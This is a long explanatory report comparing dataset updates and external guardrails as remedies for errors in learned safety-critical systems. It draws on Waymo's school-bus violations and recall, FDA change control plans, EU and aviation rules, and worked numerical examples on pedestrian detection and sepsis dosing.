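In its November letter, Austin ISD had demanded that Waymo stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. This would have narrowed the operating domain without changing the software. WSMV's *Self-driving Waymo vehicles repeatedly passed stopped school buses, officials say* (2025) quotes Sneed as saying that Waymo "did not agree with our risk assessment and respectfully declined to stop operating". Waymo did not answer when Reuters asked why, according to a Reuters report carried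 by Republic World (2025).

| Measure | Type | Known result |
|---|---|---|
| Update of 5–17 November 2025 | Software change; Waymo has not said whether it involved rules, retraining or both | Violations continued, some of them with other causes |
| Recording the lights of seven buses | New data | Two or three more violations; Waymo has not said how it used the data |
| Question to a remote assistant | Human check | A wrong answer on 12 January 2026 sent the car past the bus |
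| No driving in school-run hours | Narrower operating domain | Waymo declined |

Of the four measures, only the restriction would have worked without anyone knowing why the cars were passing buses. A car that isn't on the road can't pass a bus, whether the cause would have been a bad prediction, an unfamiliar light or an assistant's mistake. Koopman argues that Waymo should have removed stopped school buses from its operating domain early on, once it was clear that the cars handled them badly.

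Under the district's version, Waymo would have lost just over eight hours of service each school day. Koopman proposes several narrower ones. The cars could avoid bus stops around their scheduled times, which school districts publish, or Waymo could put safety drivers in cars that operate near school buses. He adds that Austin's district has apparently had a bus-tracking app since 2016. Timetables and tracking data would also give the car a source of ground truth that doesn't depend on its cameras, although buses run late and an app can lose its signal.

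A restriction can also shift some of the danger to human-driven cars. If Waymo's cars stay off the road, some of their passengers will travel with human drivers, who also pass stopped school buses. On East Oltorf Street, five of the six vehicles that passed the bus were ordinary passenger cars. Waymo says its cars have 92 percent fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human drivers do in the same cities. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) cites two independent analyses that support Waymo's general claim that its cars are safer than human drivers.

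Koopman argues that a good average safety record doesn't excuse a specific, avoidable danger. He wants a robotaxi to be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver in each situation, and he considers a stopped school bus one of the clearest situations on the road. His standard fits this case better than the average does, because Waymo could have kept most of its safety benefit while avoiding the places and times where its cars were known to fail.

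Waymo accepted a restriction of this kind a few months later. After its cars made errors around construction zones in 2026, it limited freeway driving until it could find and address the causes. It began updating the software on 16 June and started to return to freeways on 25 June, according to a later recall report to NHTSA. Limiting freeway driving probably disrupted service less than a ban during school hours would have, because a car can often take another road, while the ban would have stopped all trips at busy times of day.

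### Counts without a rate

Waymo and its critics disagree about whether its cars are worse than human drivers around school buses. To settle that, they would need a rate:

$$\text{violation rate} = \frac{\text{stopped school buses passed illegally}}{\text{stopped school buses encountered}}$$

The districts counted the violations, but no public figure exists for how often Waymo's cars encountered stopped school buses in either city. In Austin, 1.5 violations a week would be a rate of 1 percent if the cars met 150 stopped buses a week, and 0.1 percent if they met 1,500. Waymo has said only that its cars safely handle thousands of school-bus encounters a week across the country. In December, NHTSA asked Waymo to report by 20 January how many times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus.

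KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025) reports that Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, said the company believed the November updates had improved performance "to a level better than human drivers". Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's safety board reviewed figures on how often people pass school buses illegally, but the report filed with NHTSA contains neither those figures nor Waymo's own rate.

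Koopman tries to compare Waymo with human drivers using public numbers. Waymo had about 200 cars in Austin and 24 violations by his count, a rate of 12 percent. Austin ISD had issued more than 7,000 violations to all drivers in an area of about 700,000 residents, which he treats as a rate of roughly 1 percent. But a robotaxi is on the road most of the day, while a private car is usually parked. If each robotaxi met 12 times as many stopped buses as a typical resident did, the two groups would have about the same number of violations per stopped bus. His figures show that Waymo had a problem worth fixing, but they don't show that its cars were worse than human drivers.

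He also cites a district official who said that about 98 percent of the people ticketed in the first semester did not get a second ticket. Only the driver who is fined learns from the fine, whereas a software fix can correct every car at once. A software defect can also affect every car, and Waymo estimated that all 3,067 recalled vehicles had this one.

Waymo says that none of the violations covered by the recall led to a collision, and that the sensors and software for avoiding people kept working while the cars drove past the buses. Those systems are a second layer of protection, but there have been too few incidents to show how well they work. Even if none of the 32 passes that the two districts had recorded by the end of January led to a collision, the $3/p$ rule would show only that collisions occur in fewer than about 9 percent of such passes.

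### The recall query of November 2026

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to determine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. The agency wrote that "a majority of incidents occurred after" the date of the remedy, as quoted in Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) adds that the agency kept the total confidential and that a query is not a finding that the fix failed.

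The districts' published counts suggest the opposite. Of the 32 incidents they had recorded by the end of January, about ten at most came after 17 November. NHTSA must therefore have counted incidents that the districts had not announced by then, or left out some of the earlier ones. Waymo may have reported additional incidents from its own records, and others may have happened later in 2026.

The rate of incidents could also have fallen sharply even if most of them happened after the fix, because the period after the fix is much longer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Waymo's cars passed 20 buses in the 13 weeks before the fix and 30 in the 50 weeks after it. Sixty percent of the incidents would have happened after the fix, although the weekly number fell from about 1.5 to 0.6. School holidays and changes in the size of the fleet would complicate the comparison further.

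Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports Waymo's response that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March 2026". If Austin's cameras and police worked as before, that would be a substantial change. At the autumn 2025 rate of 1.5 violations a week, the district would have recorded about 30 in 20 weeks of term. But a citation requires someone to film the car and act on the footage, so the absence of citations can't rule out incidents on streets where buses have no cameras. Waymo also didn't specify in this response which improvements it made or when, so the response doesn't show whether new software, new data or better remote assistance made the difference.

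## How regulators treat a retrained model and an added guardrail

Waymo installed its school-bus update in more than 3,000 cars before it filed a recall, and no agency had to approve the software first. Makers of patient monitors or autopilots usually need approval before releasing a comparable change.

| Regime | Releasing a retrained model | Adding a guardrail | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US medical devices | Follow a plan approved in advance, or make a new submission | New submission if the change could significantly affect safety | Plans legal since 2022; guidance of August 2025 is not binding |
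| EU medical devices | New assessment if the change is significant | The same | Advance plans proposed in December 2025; AI Act duties start in August 2028 |
| Aviation | Verify the whole model again and get the change approved | Verify it as ordinary software and get the change approved | Machine-learning rules and standards still in draft |
| US road vehicles | No approval; a recall if it repairs a safety defect | The same | Recall law in force; ISO standards voluntary |

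### A change plan for a medical device

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evaluates a medical device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely unchanged. It generally requires a new submission for later changes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). In 2022, Congress created an exception for changes that the manufacturer describes in advance, in a predetermined change control plan included in its submission. Once FDA has authorised the device and the plan together, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without a new submission.

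Both the 2024 and the current 2025 editions of FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* divide the plan into three parts. The description of modifications lists a small number of specific changes and the performance expected from each. The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect data and retrain, test and release the model, including the results the new version must achieve. The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change, alone and combined with the others.

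One of FDA's hypothetical examples is intensive care software that sounds an alarm when heart signals, blood pressure and oxygen level show that a patient is becoming unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain the model to reduce false alarms. Under its plan, the false alarm rate must fall significantly, and sensitivity must stay within a set margin of the original device's. Sensitivity is the share of unstable episodes that the software detects.

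FDA leaves the numbers blank, so suppose that the original detects 92 percent of episodes and the margin is 2 percentage points. The manufacturer collects new data, keeps the test data away from the developers and retrains the model. On 1,000 test episodes, the new model misses 20 that the original caught and catches 15 that the original missed, so its sensitivity is 91.5 percent. With $n$ episodes, $b$ newly missed and $c$ newly caught, the lower 95 percent confidence limit for the change is approximately

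$$\frac{c-b}{n} - 1.645\,\frac{\sqrt{b+c-(b-c)^2/n}}{n} \approx -1.5 \text{ percentage points}$$

That is inside the margin, so the model passes if false alarms have fallen enough. With only 200 episodes and the same percentages, the limit would be about −2.7 points and the model would fail, which gives the manufacturer a reason to collect enough test data. But the criterion covers only the net change, so the model passes even though it misses 20 episodes that the old one caught, unless the manufacturer's plan also caps regressions.

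The FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the version immediately before it. The comparison with the original prevents a slow decline in performance. If each update only had to stay within 2 points of the previous version, five updates that each lost 1.5 points would all pass, but the total loss would be 7.5 points.

If the model fails, the manufacturer must record the failure and keep the old model in use. It can repeat the test only if it finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan. If the model passes, the manufacturer updates the labelling, tells users what has changed, documents the change and releases the model. FDA does not review the result before release, and does not intend to review it when the manufacturer next makes a submission for the device.

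However, the permission covers only changes made and tested as the plan describes. In a variant of the example, the retrained model turns out to predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer needs a new submission before it can claim this ability, because the plan contained no method for testing predictions. In another example, a company needs a new submission because it retrains its ventilator software as planned but has to determine the correct answers by a different method from the one in its protocol. If a company departs from its plan and releases the change anyway, selling the device generally becomes illegal, and FDA can have it seized.

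FDA has no special route for adding a guardrail. A manufacturer that wants to add a dose cap to an insulin pump after an accident generally needs a new submission if the cap could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, even though the cap is meant to make the pump safer. FDA has drafted a policy on change plans for devices in general, which might let manufacturers plan some guardrails in advance. But a guardrail is usually designed for a particular hazard, so manufacturers can't plan one for a hazard they haven't noticed. Retraining is easier to plan because the procedure for collecting data, training and testing can be the same whatever fault the new data correct.

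### One update made under a plan

Fibresolve is software that helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs, from CT scans. Its second version adds a network that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) compares the two versions on the same 300 patients. Some of the researchers work for the manufacturer.

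The new version detected the disease in 37 of the 83 patients who had it (44.6 percent), and the old version detected it in 34 (41.0 percent). The new version also gave slightly fewer false positives. The 95 percent confidence interval for the change in sensitivity ran from −1.2 to +9.1 points, so its lower end was well above the plan's margin of −10 points. The system still uses the old version when a patient's lung measurement is missing, as it was for 29 of the 300.

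The update seems harmless and may be a small improvement, but the margin was wide. A fall of 10 points from 41 percent would mean missing about a quarter of the patients the old version found. The 300 patients also came from the study that supported the original authorisation. Reusing them makes the comparison direct, and none were in the training data. But developers can learn from repeated results on one test set, and FDA asks manufacturers who reuse test data how they will prevent this.

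Few manufacturers have such plans. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that Patryk Dabek and colleagues at Washington University found them for 43 of the 794 AI-enabled devices (5.4 percent) that FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. FDA did not issue its final guidance until late 2024, so the figure may rise. Dabek and colleagues think there are also barriers that nobody has identified yet.

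### The European Union's test for a substantial modification

In the European Union, most medical software needs an assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that checks devices against the law. Under the Medical Device Regulation, a significant change can require a new assessment. Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026) write in *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* that the cost and paperwork often lead manufacturers to sell a model that never changes. The article gives no figures for how often this happens, and Cobbaert works for the device maker Philips. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed adding change plans to the regulation, and legislators were still negotiating in August 2026.

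The AI Act of 2024 adds a second set of requirements for high-risk systems, including medical AI that a notified body must assess. Article 10 requires training, validation and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative, and as complete and free of errors as possible for the intended purpose. The data must also reflect the places and circumstances in which people will use the system. Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy and robustness, and lists backup and fail-safe plans among the ways to achieve robustness. A dataset update can therefore help a company comply with Article 10, and a guardrail can help with Article 15.

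After release, the company needs a new assessment if it makes a "substantial modification", meaning a change that was not foreseen in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's purpose. An unplanned retraining or guardrail can qualify, because the definition makes no exception for changes that improve safety. Changes that the company specified in advance and documented for the first assessment are exempt. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how detailed the advance description must be.

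None of these high-risk duties applies yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, an amendment adopted in July 2026, postponed them to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. They start in December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act itself lists, such as safety software for managing road traffic. Freyer and colleagues add that the Commission may limit the Act's requirements where device law already protects patients equally well, and has until 2 August 2027 to adopt the necessary rules.

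Articles 10 and 15 apply to cars and aircraft only indirectly. The Commission must take their requirements into account when it writes new rules under the EU's vehicle and aviation laws.

### Aviation and the level of assurance

In November 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposed rules on trustworthy AI, which are not yet binding. They build on learning assurance, EASA's term for evidence that the data, the training process and the finished model suit the operating domain. EASA's 2024 concept paper also covers cases where this evidence is incomplete. Developers can then reduce the remaining risk with a guardrail that monitors the model's output and switches to a conventional backup.

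The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are jointly writing more detailed instructions, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), their presentation of the seventh draft, describes a first edition limited to supervised models, which learn from labelled examples. Engineers must finish training the model before deployment, and it may not adapt in service. In August 2025, the committee was working through about 1,800 comments from the first ballot and planned to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the page of the European working group, lists the document as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026.

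Fixed models are easier to approve because the model in the aircraft is the one that engineers tested. If a model kept learning in flight, the test results would apply to an earlier version, and two aircraft in the same fleet could soon respond differently to the same situation.

Engineers can still retrain a fixed model on the ground and release it as a new version. After changing ordinary aviation software, they repeat verification only for the affected parts, but they can't limit it this way for a retrained network. They can use established software standards for a guardrail written as ordinary code. The National Academies committee warns that the usual code checks, such as tracing each piece of code to a requirement, may not be enough for learned components.

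A guardrail can also reduce the evidence required for the learned component. Aviation engineers develop each part to an assurance level that depends on the harm its failure could cause, and level A requires the most rigorous work.

| Worst effect of a failure | Assurance level |
|---|---|
| Catastrophic, such as loss of the aircraft | A |
| Hazardous | B |
| Major | C |
| Minor | D |
| None | E |

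The draft standard for machine learning can't be used above level C. A learned component whose failure could destroy the aircraft would need level A if used on its own, so the standard doesn't cover it. But ARP4754, SAE's general standard for developing aircraft systems, lets engineers develop two independent parts to different levels if no single failure would destroy the aircraft. They can develop one part to level A and the other to a level as low as C, provided that the second part's failure alone would not justify a higher level.

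Suppose a learned autopilot could fly an aircraft into a hill, but a conventional guardrail reliably takes over first. Engineers could then develop the guardrail to level A and the autopilot to level C, the highest level the draft standard covers for learned components. ARP4754 also allows two independent parts at level B, but a learned autopilot at that level would fall outside the draft standard.

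The guardrail also makes later dataset updates easier. Each retrained version of the autopilot needs evidence only for level C, and the guardrail needs no new verification if its safety argument does not depend on the model. The drone standard ASTM F3269 applies the same principle.

Engineers cannot justify lowering the autopilot's assurance level if a common cause, such as an error in a shared altitude signal, can make the autopilot and the guardrail fail together. They also cannot justify it if the guardrail catches only some of the dangerous outputs, because the autopilot's failure alone can still be catastrophic.

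### Cars and the law on recalls

In the US, car manufacturers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, and they can send a retrained model or a new guardrail to a whole fleet without asking NHTSA for approval. But a manufacturer that finds a safety defect must report it to NHTSA within five working days, notify owners and repair the cars for free. An update that repairs such a defect counts as a recall even if no car goes to a workshop.

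Companies don't always report safety updates as recalls. In 2021, Tesla sent out an update that helped its driver-assistance system detect the flashing lights of emergency vehicles in the dark. NHTSA asked why the company had not filed a recall, since cars using the system had hit stopped emergency vehicles. In December 2023, Tesla filed a recall for about two million cars to add stronger controls against driver inattention. The same reporting duty applies to updates that improve detection and updates that add safeguards around it.

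The law therefore makes both remedies equally easy to release. It also gives companies a reason to describe a safety fix as a routine improvement, because recalls are public and can lead to lawsuits and press coverage.

Countries that apply UN Regulation 156, including those in the European Union, require manufacturers to check whether an update affects characteristics that the authorities approved. If it does, the manufacturer may need an extended or new approval before installing the update.

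International standards for cars are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. Under ISO 21448 (2022), engineers who find an unacceptable risk can improve the system, restrict the function or return control to the driver, and must then evaluate the risk again. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) applies this kind of safety work to AI in vehicles and covers the choice of data, testing and monitoring in use. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can publish before there is enough agreement for a full standard. A company that follows these documents needs new safety evidence when it retrains a model or adds a guardrail.

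### Moving the safety function out of the learned component

Outside these industries, engineers often start from general functional-safety standards such as IEC 61508. ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) describes how AI fits into functional-safety work. It classifies AI technologies by how well existing safety standards apply to them, and uses of AI by how much a safety function depends on the AI.

A deep network that decides when a factory robot must stop is difficult on both counts. If a laser-based guardrail makes that decision instead, safety depends much less on the network. A guardrail can therefore make the learned component easier to approve, as in aviation. But TR 5469 is a technical report, so it contains only guidance and a company can't be certified against it. ISO and IEC have been drafting a three-part successor, TS 22440, that includes requirements.

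### Which remedy the rules make cheaper

Aviation rules favour the guardrail. Engineers can verify it with established methods, it can lower the assurance level required of the learned component, and it can stay in place when they retrain the model. Because every new version of the model needs testing and approval, a manufacturer may have little reason to correct faults that the guardrail already catches. The aircraft may stay safe, but the guardrail may intervene more often than necessary.

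US medical rules can favor retraining over adding a guardrail. A manufacturer with an approved plan for retraining can release a new model as soon as it passes the agreed tests, whereas an unplanned guardrail may need a new submission. After an accident, the company might retrain first because that is quicker, even if a simple dose limit would protect patients better. For the many devices without a plan, either change can require a submission. European manufacturers often face an assessment for either, so they may leave the device as it is.

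### Does approval in advance weaken scrutiny?

Critics of change plans can argue that FDA approves a procedure and never checks the result. The manufacturer collects the data, runs the tests and decides whether its own product has passed. If the agreed margin is too wide, as it arguably was for Fibresolve, a company can follow the plan and still release a worse model. Outsiders may also find the plans hard to check. Dabek and colleagues found all four of the elements they looked for in only 72 percent of the plans, although they worked from FDA's databases, which may omit material the agency saw.

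Supporters can reply that the manufacturer has to set the pass mark before it has any results, so it can't choose a test that its new model happens to pass. FDA can also reject a plan whose margin is too wide. Without a plan, companies would delay many updates or never make them, rather than submit them for closer scrutiny. The white paper *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation* warns of such delays, and a frozen model can become less accurate as patients and equipment change.

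This is a good defence of plans for narrow changes with a clear measure of success, such as fewer false alarms at nearly the same sensitivity. It is weaker on performance after release, when the model may be used on patients unlike those in the test. *AEGIS*, a proposal for monitoring medical AI in use, notes that gradual loss of accuracy is not a reportable event, so FDA's database of adverse events can't capture it. FDA expects manufacturers to monitor their devices, but the Congressional Research Service describes an open debate over whether the agency needs new powers to oversee performance after release. Congress has ordered FDA to report on whether its current powers are enough.

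## Choosing between the two and combining them

Approval rules can make one remedy quicker to release, but engineers still have to work out which would prevent more harm. The answer depends mostly on what caused the error and whether anything outside the model can reveal it in time.

| | Dataset update | Guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| Time to deploy | Long if the failed condition is rare, because engineers must first record or simulate it | Short for a limit in software, long if every vehicle needs a new sensor |
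| Main cost | Finding and labelling examples, paid once per update | Design and proof, plus any sensor, paid again for each vehicle |
| Errors reached | Errors that come from the data and that engineers have noticed | Errors of any cause, if an independent signal reveals them |
| Evidence needed | Tests of the whole model, since any output may have changed | Proof of the limit, or a count of the model's errors that it catches |
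| Lost availability | None, unless the new model is more hesitant | False stops and slower operation |
| Upkeep | New data whenever conditions change | New maps and thresholds, and a retest with each new model |

The cause of an error often determines which method to use. A detector trained on summer images may fail to recognise people in winter coats. Ferreira and colleagues call this a semantic shift, and write that neither a backup sensor nor noise removal can handle it. When a faulty camera fills the image with noise, however, they list a backup sensor among the solutions, and more training data will not restore a pedestrian hidden by the noise.

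Guardrails reduce availability more than dataset updates do. A guardrail that can't distinguish a pedestrian from a moving vehicle has to stop the car for both, which Ferreira and colleagues judge too conservative.

Which remedy is cheaper depends on the size of the fleet. Suppose a programme to record and label night driving costs $5 million and an extra sensor costs $200 per car (both figures are invented). The sensor is cheaper for a fleet of fewer than 25,000 cars. Above that, the data are cheaper, but the next fault will need another programme, whereas the sensor may already catch it.

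The two approaches also need different amounts of test data. By the $3/p$ rule, a team needs about 30,000 encounters without a miss to show that a model misses fewer than one pedestrian in 10,000. To show that a guardrail lets through fewer than one in ten of the model's misses, the team needs only about 30 misses, all of them caught. A good model rarely makes 30 misses, so engineers may create some by deleting pedestrians from the recogniser's output. *Safety*, a chapter from the same textbook as *Planning for Mistakes*, suggests injecting wrong predictions into systems in service, so that developers feel obliged to design for them. For a braking system, a simulator or test track is a better place to do this. Artificial misses can also overstate how well the guardrail works if engineers spread them evenly over all conditions, because real misses cluster in darkness and fog, where the guardrail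 may also be weak.

### A million encounters with pedestrians

In this invented example, a fleet of cars has a million encounters with pedestrians, 2 percent of them at night in rain. The recogniser misses one pedestrian in 100 in those conditions and one in 10,000 otherwise, which gives

$$980{,}000 \times 0.0001 + 20{,}000 \times 0.01 = 98 + 200 = 298$$

misses. The engineers could collect night data that cuts the night rate tenfold. They could also add a guardrail that catches 90 percent of misses and stops the car needlessly once in 1,000 encounters. A weaker guardrail does equally well in ordinary conditions but catches only half of the misses at night, because rain and darkness affect its sensor too. Or they could stop driving on rainy nights.

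| Remedy | Misses in ordinary conditions | Misses at night in rain | Total | False stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98 | 200 | 298 | 0 |
| Night data | 98 | 20 | 118 | 0 |
| Guardrail | 10 | 20 | 30 | 1,000 |
| Weaker guardrail | 10 | 100 | 110 | 1,000 |
| Night data and guardrail | 10 | 2 | 12 | 1,000 |
| Night data and weaker guardrail | 10 | 10 | 20 | 1,000 |
| No driving at night in rain | 98 | 0 | 98 | 0 |

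The guardrail is far better than the dataset update if it works equally well in all conditions. If it shares the recogniser's weakness at night, the two remedies are about equally good, but the guardrail also causes 1,000 false stops. A team that knows only the guardrail's average performance can't tell which case applies.

The night data prevent 90 further misses when added to the weaker guardrail, but only 18 when added to the strong one. So engineers who already have a guardrail should collect data for the conditions in which both the model and the guardrail fail, which may not be the conditions where the model alone does worst.

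A guardrail likewise helps less once the data are better. With the old model, the strong guardrail prevents 268 misses but causes 1,000 false stops, or about four for each miss prevented. With the retrained model, it prevents 106 misses and causes more than nine false stops for each. The guardrail is probably still worth using if a false stop is a brief delay in a quiet street, but that is doubtful if the stop happens on a motorway.

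The table is generous to the data in two ways. It assumes no regressions, but ordinary encounters are so numerous that a small one would cancel the gain. If retraining raised the ordinary miss rate from 1 to 3 in 10,000, the total would be 314, more than before the update. It also assumes that a tenfold improvement is within reach. On a learning curve with an exponent of 0.3, it would take

$$10^{1/0.3} \approx 2{,}150$$

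times as many night images, and with an exponent of 0.5 it would take 100 times as many. A team can manage that if the original data contained almost no rainy nights, but hardly otherwise.

The comparison also depends on how long each measure takes to put in place. Suppose the fleet has a million encounters a month, the night data take six months and the weaker guardrail takes two. Over the first year, the fleet would have about 2,500 misses with the data and about 1,700 with the guardrail, even though the monthly totals are nearly equal once each measure is in place. If the guardrail needed a new sensor in every car and took ten months, the fleet would have about 3,200 misses. Keeping the cars off the road on rainy nights from the first day would result in about 1,200.

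### Where people disagree

*AI Guardrails*, which the University of York introduced in *New white paper* (2024), ranks ways of controlling the risks of AI. External controls that engineers can assure by conventional methods come first, and changes to the model come fourth. The case for this order is strong where such a control exists, because engineers can, for example, verify a speed limit against a written specification and keep it when they replace the model. However, York also questions in its announcement whether talk of guardrails is over-simplistic, and calls for more specific risk controls, especially for general-purpose AI.

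One difficulty with any such order is that changes to a model are not all alike. *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (Varshney, 2016) applies four traditional safety strategies to learned components, including inherently safe design, which removes a hazard instead of controlling it, as when engineers fill an airship with a gas other than hydrogen. The model changes Varshney puts in this category are using models that people can interpret and leaving out inputs that don't cause the outcome. A bear detector that never receives the background can't mistake snow for a bear, so no external check has to catch that error. Most dataset updates only make an error rarer, so a low rank seems fair for them.

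Developers of end-to-end driving systems, in which one network does the whole task, put data first. Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0* says that when Alex Kendall started the British company Wayve in 2017, most self-driving software consisted of huge hand-written programs meant to cover every edge case, such as getting past double-parked cars. He bet that nobody can write rules for everything that happens on a road, but that a network can generalise from experience. Ingenia's *Wayve is scaling self-driving AI around the world* offers some support, reporting that Wayve's system adapted quickly to driving on the other side of the road in San Francisco.

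That is good evidence that the network can learn to drive in a new place. It is weaker evidence about rare failures, because Wayve's cars in London have carried legally required safety drivers since 2020, so the record so far is of a network with a human guardrail. When the company began offering rides there through Uber, a licensed driver still supervised from inside the car, IoT Insider reports.

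Waymo also relies increasingly on large learned models, but it opposes relying on them alone. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo's Thirumalai says the company tried pure end-to-end systems and found them "not able to meet our safety bar at the scale that we operate". Waymo competes with the companies that build such systems, so its assessment is not neutral.

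Some guardrails also work with end-to-end designs. A network that outputs steering and braking commands can still have a speed cap, since the cap depends only on the command and the free distance. But a purely end-to-end design has no intermediate output, such as a list of detected pedestrians, that a guardrail could compare with lidar. The main question is whether a team can find enough independent checks on the final command to make up for that.

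The National Academies committee wants both remedies. In Frueh's account of its webinar, Dietterich asks for continual data collection and retraining, and for redundancy, so that the system switches to a more reliable backup when a mistake is likely. Pappas calls safeguards against misclassification "the most immediate challenge that we face". The committee's report describes the accuracy target for a learned component as a trade-off between the cost of data, the resulting error rate, and the cost and complexity of handling errors elsewhere in the design.

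The pedestrian example can put numbers on that trade-off. Suppose the fleet may have no more than 20 misses in a million encounters. With the old recogniser, the guardrail must catch

$$1 - \frac{20}{298} \approx 93\%$$

of misses, and with the retrained one, 83 percent. If the last ten points of guardrail performance would need a costly sensor, the night data may be the cheaper way to reach the target. No amount of night data would reach it alone, because 98 misses happen in ordinary conditions. This seems the best of the positions for cars and aircraft, since it lets the hazard decide how much of each remedy to use. It assumes, though, that a guardrail is available.

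### When no limit catches the harm in time

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors treat it with fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, and adjust both as the patient's condition changes. Researchers have trained several models, including the AI Clinician, on intensive care records to recommend doses.

A guardrail can reject an absurd dose here, just as it can for insulin. But a moderate dose may be right for one patient and harmful for another, and doctors prescribe across the whole range. Too much fluid may damage the lungs only hours or days later. A blood pressure monitor detects changes sooner, but it can't show whether another dose would have been better in the end. By the time the harm can be measured, the patient has already received the dose, and no fallback can undo that. A doctor can still reject the advice, but has no independent measurement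 of the right dose either.

Developers then have to prevent the error in the model, and adding more data of the same kind may not work. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) explains that the sickest patients receive different treatments for reasons that the records capture only partly. In an invented example, a high dose of a drug reduces deaths by a fifth among both the sickest patients and the others.

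| Patients | High dose | Died | Low dose | Died |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 sickest | 160 | 64 (40%) | 40 | 20 (50%) |
| 800 others | 100 | 8 (8%) | 700 | 70 (10%) |
| All 1,000 | 260 | 72 (28%) | 740 | 90 (12%) |

In the bottom row, the high dose looks more than twice as deadly as the low one because doctors gave it mostly to the sickest patients. A model trained on records that omit severity would learn to avoid a helpful treatment, and ten thousand more such records would only increase the model's confidence in this error. Fixing this requires either adding a column that measures severity or running a trial that assigns doses at random, and both take far longer than relabelling.

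Engineers can also change what the training rewards. The University of York's *Rewards and reprimands* describes work with Imperial College London on the AI Clinician. The team defined undesirable behaviour and penalised it during training, and the model learned a different treatment strategy that the team considers appropriate and safer. Like written limits, this method works only for dangers that clinicians can define beforehand. But it teaches the model to plan around a danger, whereas an external limit steps in only at the last moment.

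*Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (2025) combines two safeguards for sepsis treatment. Clinical limits keep vital signs within safe ranges, and a check for unfamiliar cases prevents the model from recommending treatments that are rare in the data for patients in the same state, however good the predicted outcome. The combination makes sense because a learned model's most attractive predictions may come from regions where it has little data. But the check can't detect the fault in the table above, because every combination of patient and dose there is common. The evaluation also relied on measures such as agreement with doctors and estimated mortality, which can't replace outcomes in patients who received the recommended treatment.

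*The Evidence Ladder* argues that models should require more evidence the more immediate and irreversible their actions are. By that standard, a sepsis model that suggests a dose to a doctor could be deployed on much weaker evidence than one that controls the pump.

### How each remedy affects the other

A guardrail's alarms are an easy source of new training data, since each one marks a case in which the model may have been wrong. But data collected this way underrepresents the kinds of error the guardrail is worse at catching. In the pedestrian example, the weaker guardrail catches 88 of the 98 ordinary misses and 100 of the 200 at night in rain. Misses at night in rain therefore make up 67 percent of all misses but only 53 percent of those the guardrail catches.

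If engineers know how often the guardrail catches each kind of miss, they can correct the proportions by weighting each saved case by the inverse of that rate:

$$\frac{88.2}{0.9} + \frac{100}{0.5} = 98 + 200$$

Weighting the saved cases can't account for misses the guardrail never catches, because those cases were never saved. Suppose retraining on the saved cases teaches the model to handle exactly the kinds of miss that the guardrail was already catching. The model's misses fall from 298 to 110, but the number that get past the guardrail stays at 110, so the cars are no safer.

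Teams therefore need recordings that the guardrail did not select. Random sampling is inefficient, since recording one encounter in 100 would give 10,000 recordings and only about three misses. Recording one in ten of the encounters at night in rain would give 2,000 recordings and about 20 misses, half of which the guardrail let through.

New data can improve a guardrail that relies on the model's confidence. Varshney points out that an input's distance from the classifier's decision boundary, a common measure of confidence, is fairly meaningless where there are no training examples. Adding examples there gives the confidence score a basis, so engineers may need to update the data before such a guardrail can work. Varshney would send every case with a rare combination of features to a person.

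A guardrail can also hide a model that is getting worse. Suppose the fleet runs the retrained recogniser behind the strong guardrail, and a later update doubles the ordinary miss rate. The recogniser's misses rise from 118 to 216 pedestrians per million encounters, but the misses that get past the guardrail rise only from 12 to 22. Total interventions rise by just 8 percent, from about 1,106 to 1,194, because most of them are false stops. The team could easily mistake that increase for chance or the effect of a wet month. To notice the decline, they have to sort interventions into real and false ones, or measure the recogniser's own errors before the guardrail acts.

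Retraining can upset a threshold even when the model improves. A recogniser turns its raw score $z$ into a probability that a pedestrian is present:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z/T}}$$

The number $T$, called the temperature, is 1 by default. Suppose a monitor rejects any detection with a probability below 90 percent. The old model gives one doubtful shape a score of 1.2, which corresponds to a probability of 77 percent, so the monitor rejects it. If retraining doubles all the scores, the same shape gets 2.4, or 92 percent, and passes, although it is no more likely to be a pedestrian. Setting $T$ to 2 restores the old probabilities.

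The National Academies committee notes that engineers can even tune a number like $T$ while the system is in use, if the correct answer becomes known soon after the prediction. A pedestrian's actual path, for example, is recorded within seconds. For more complex outputs, such as the shape of a tumour, the committee says developers still calibrate case by case, without a general method.

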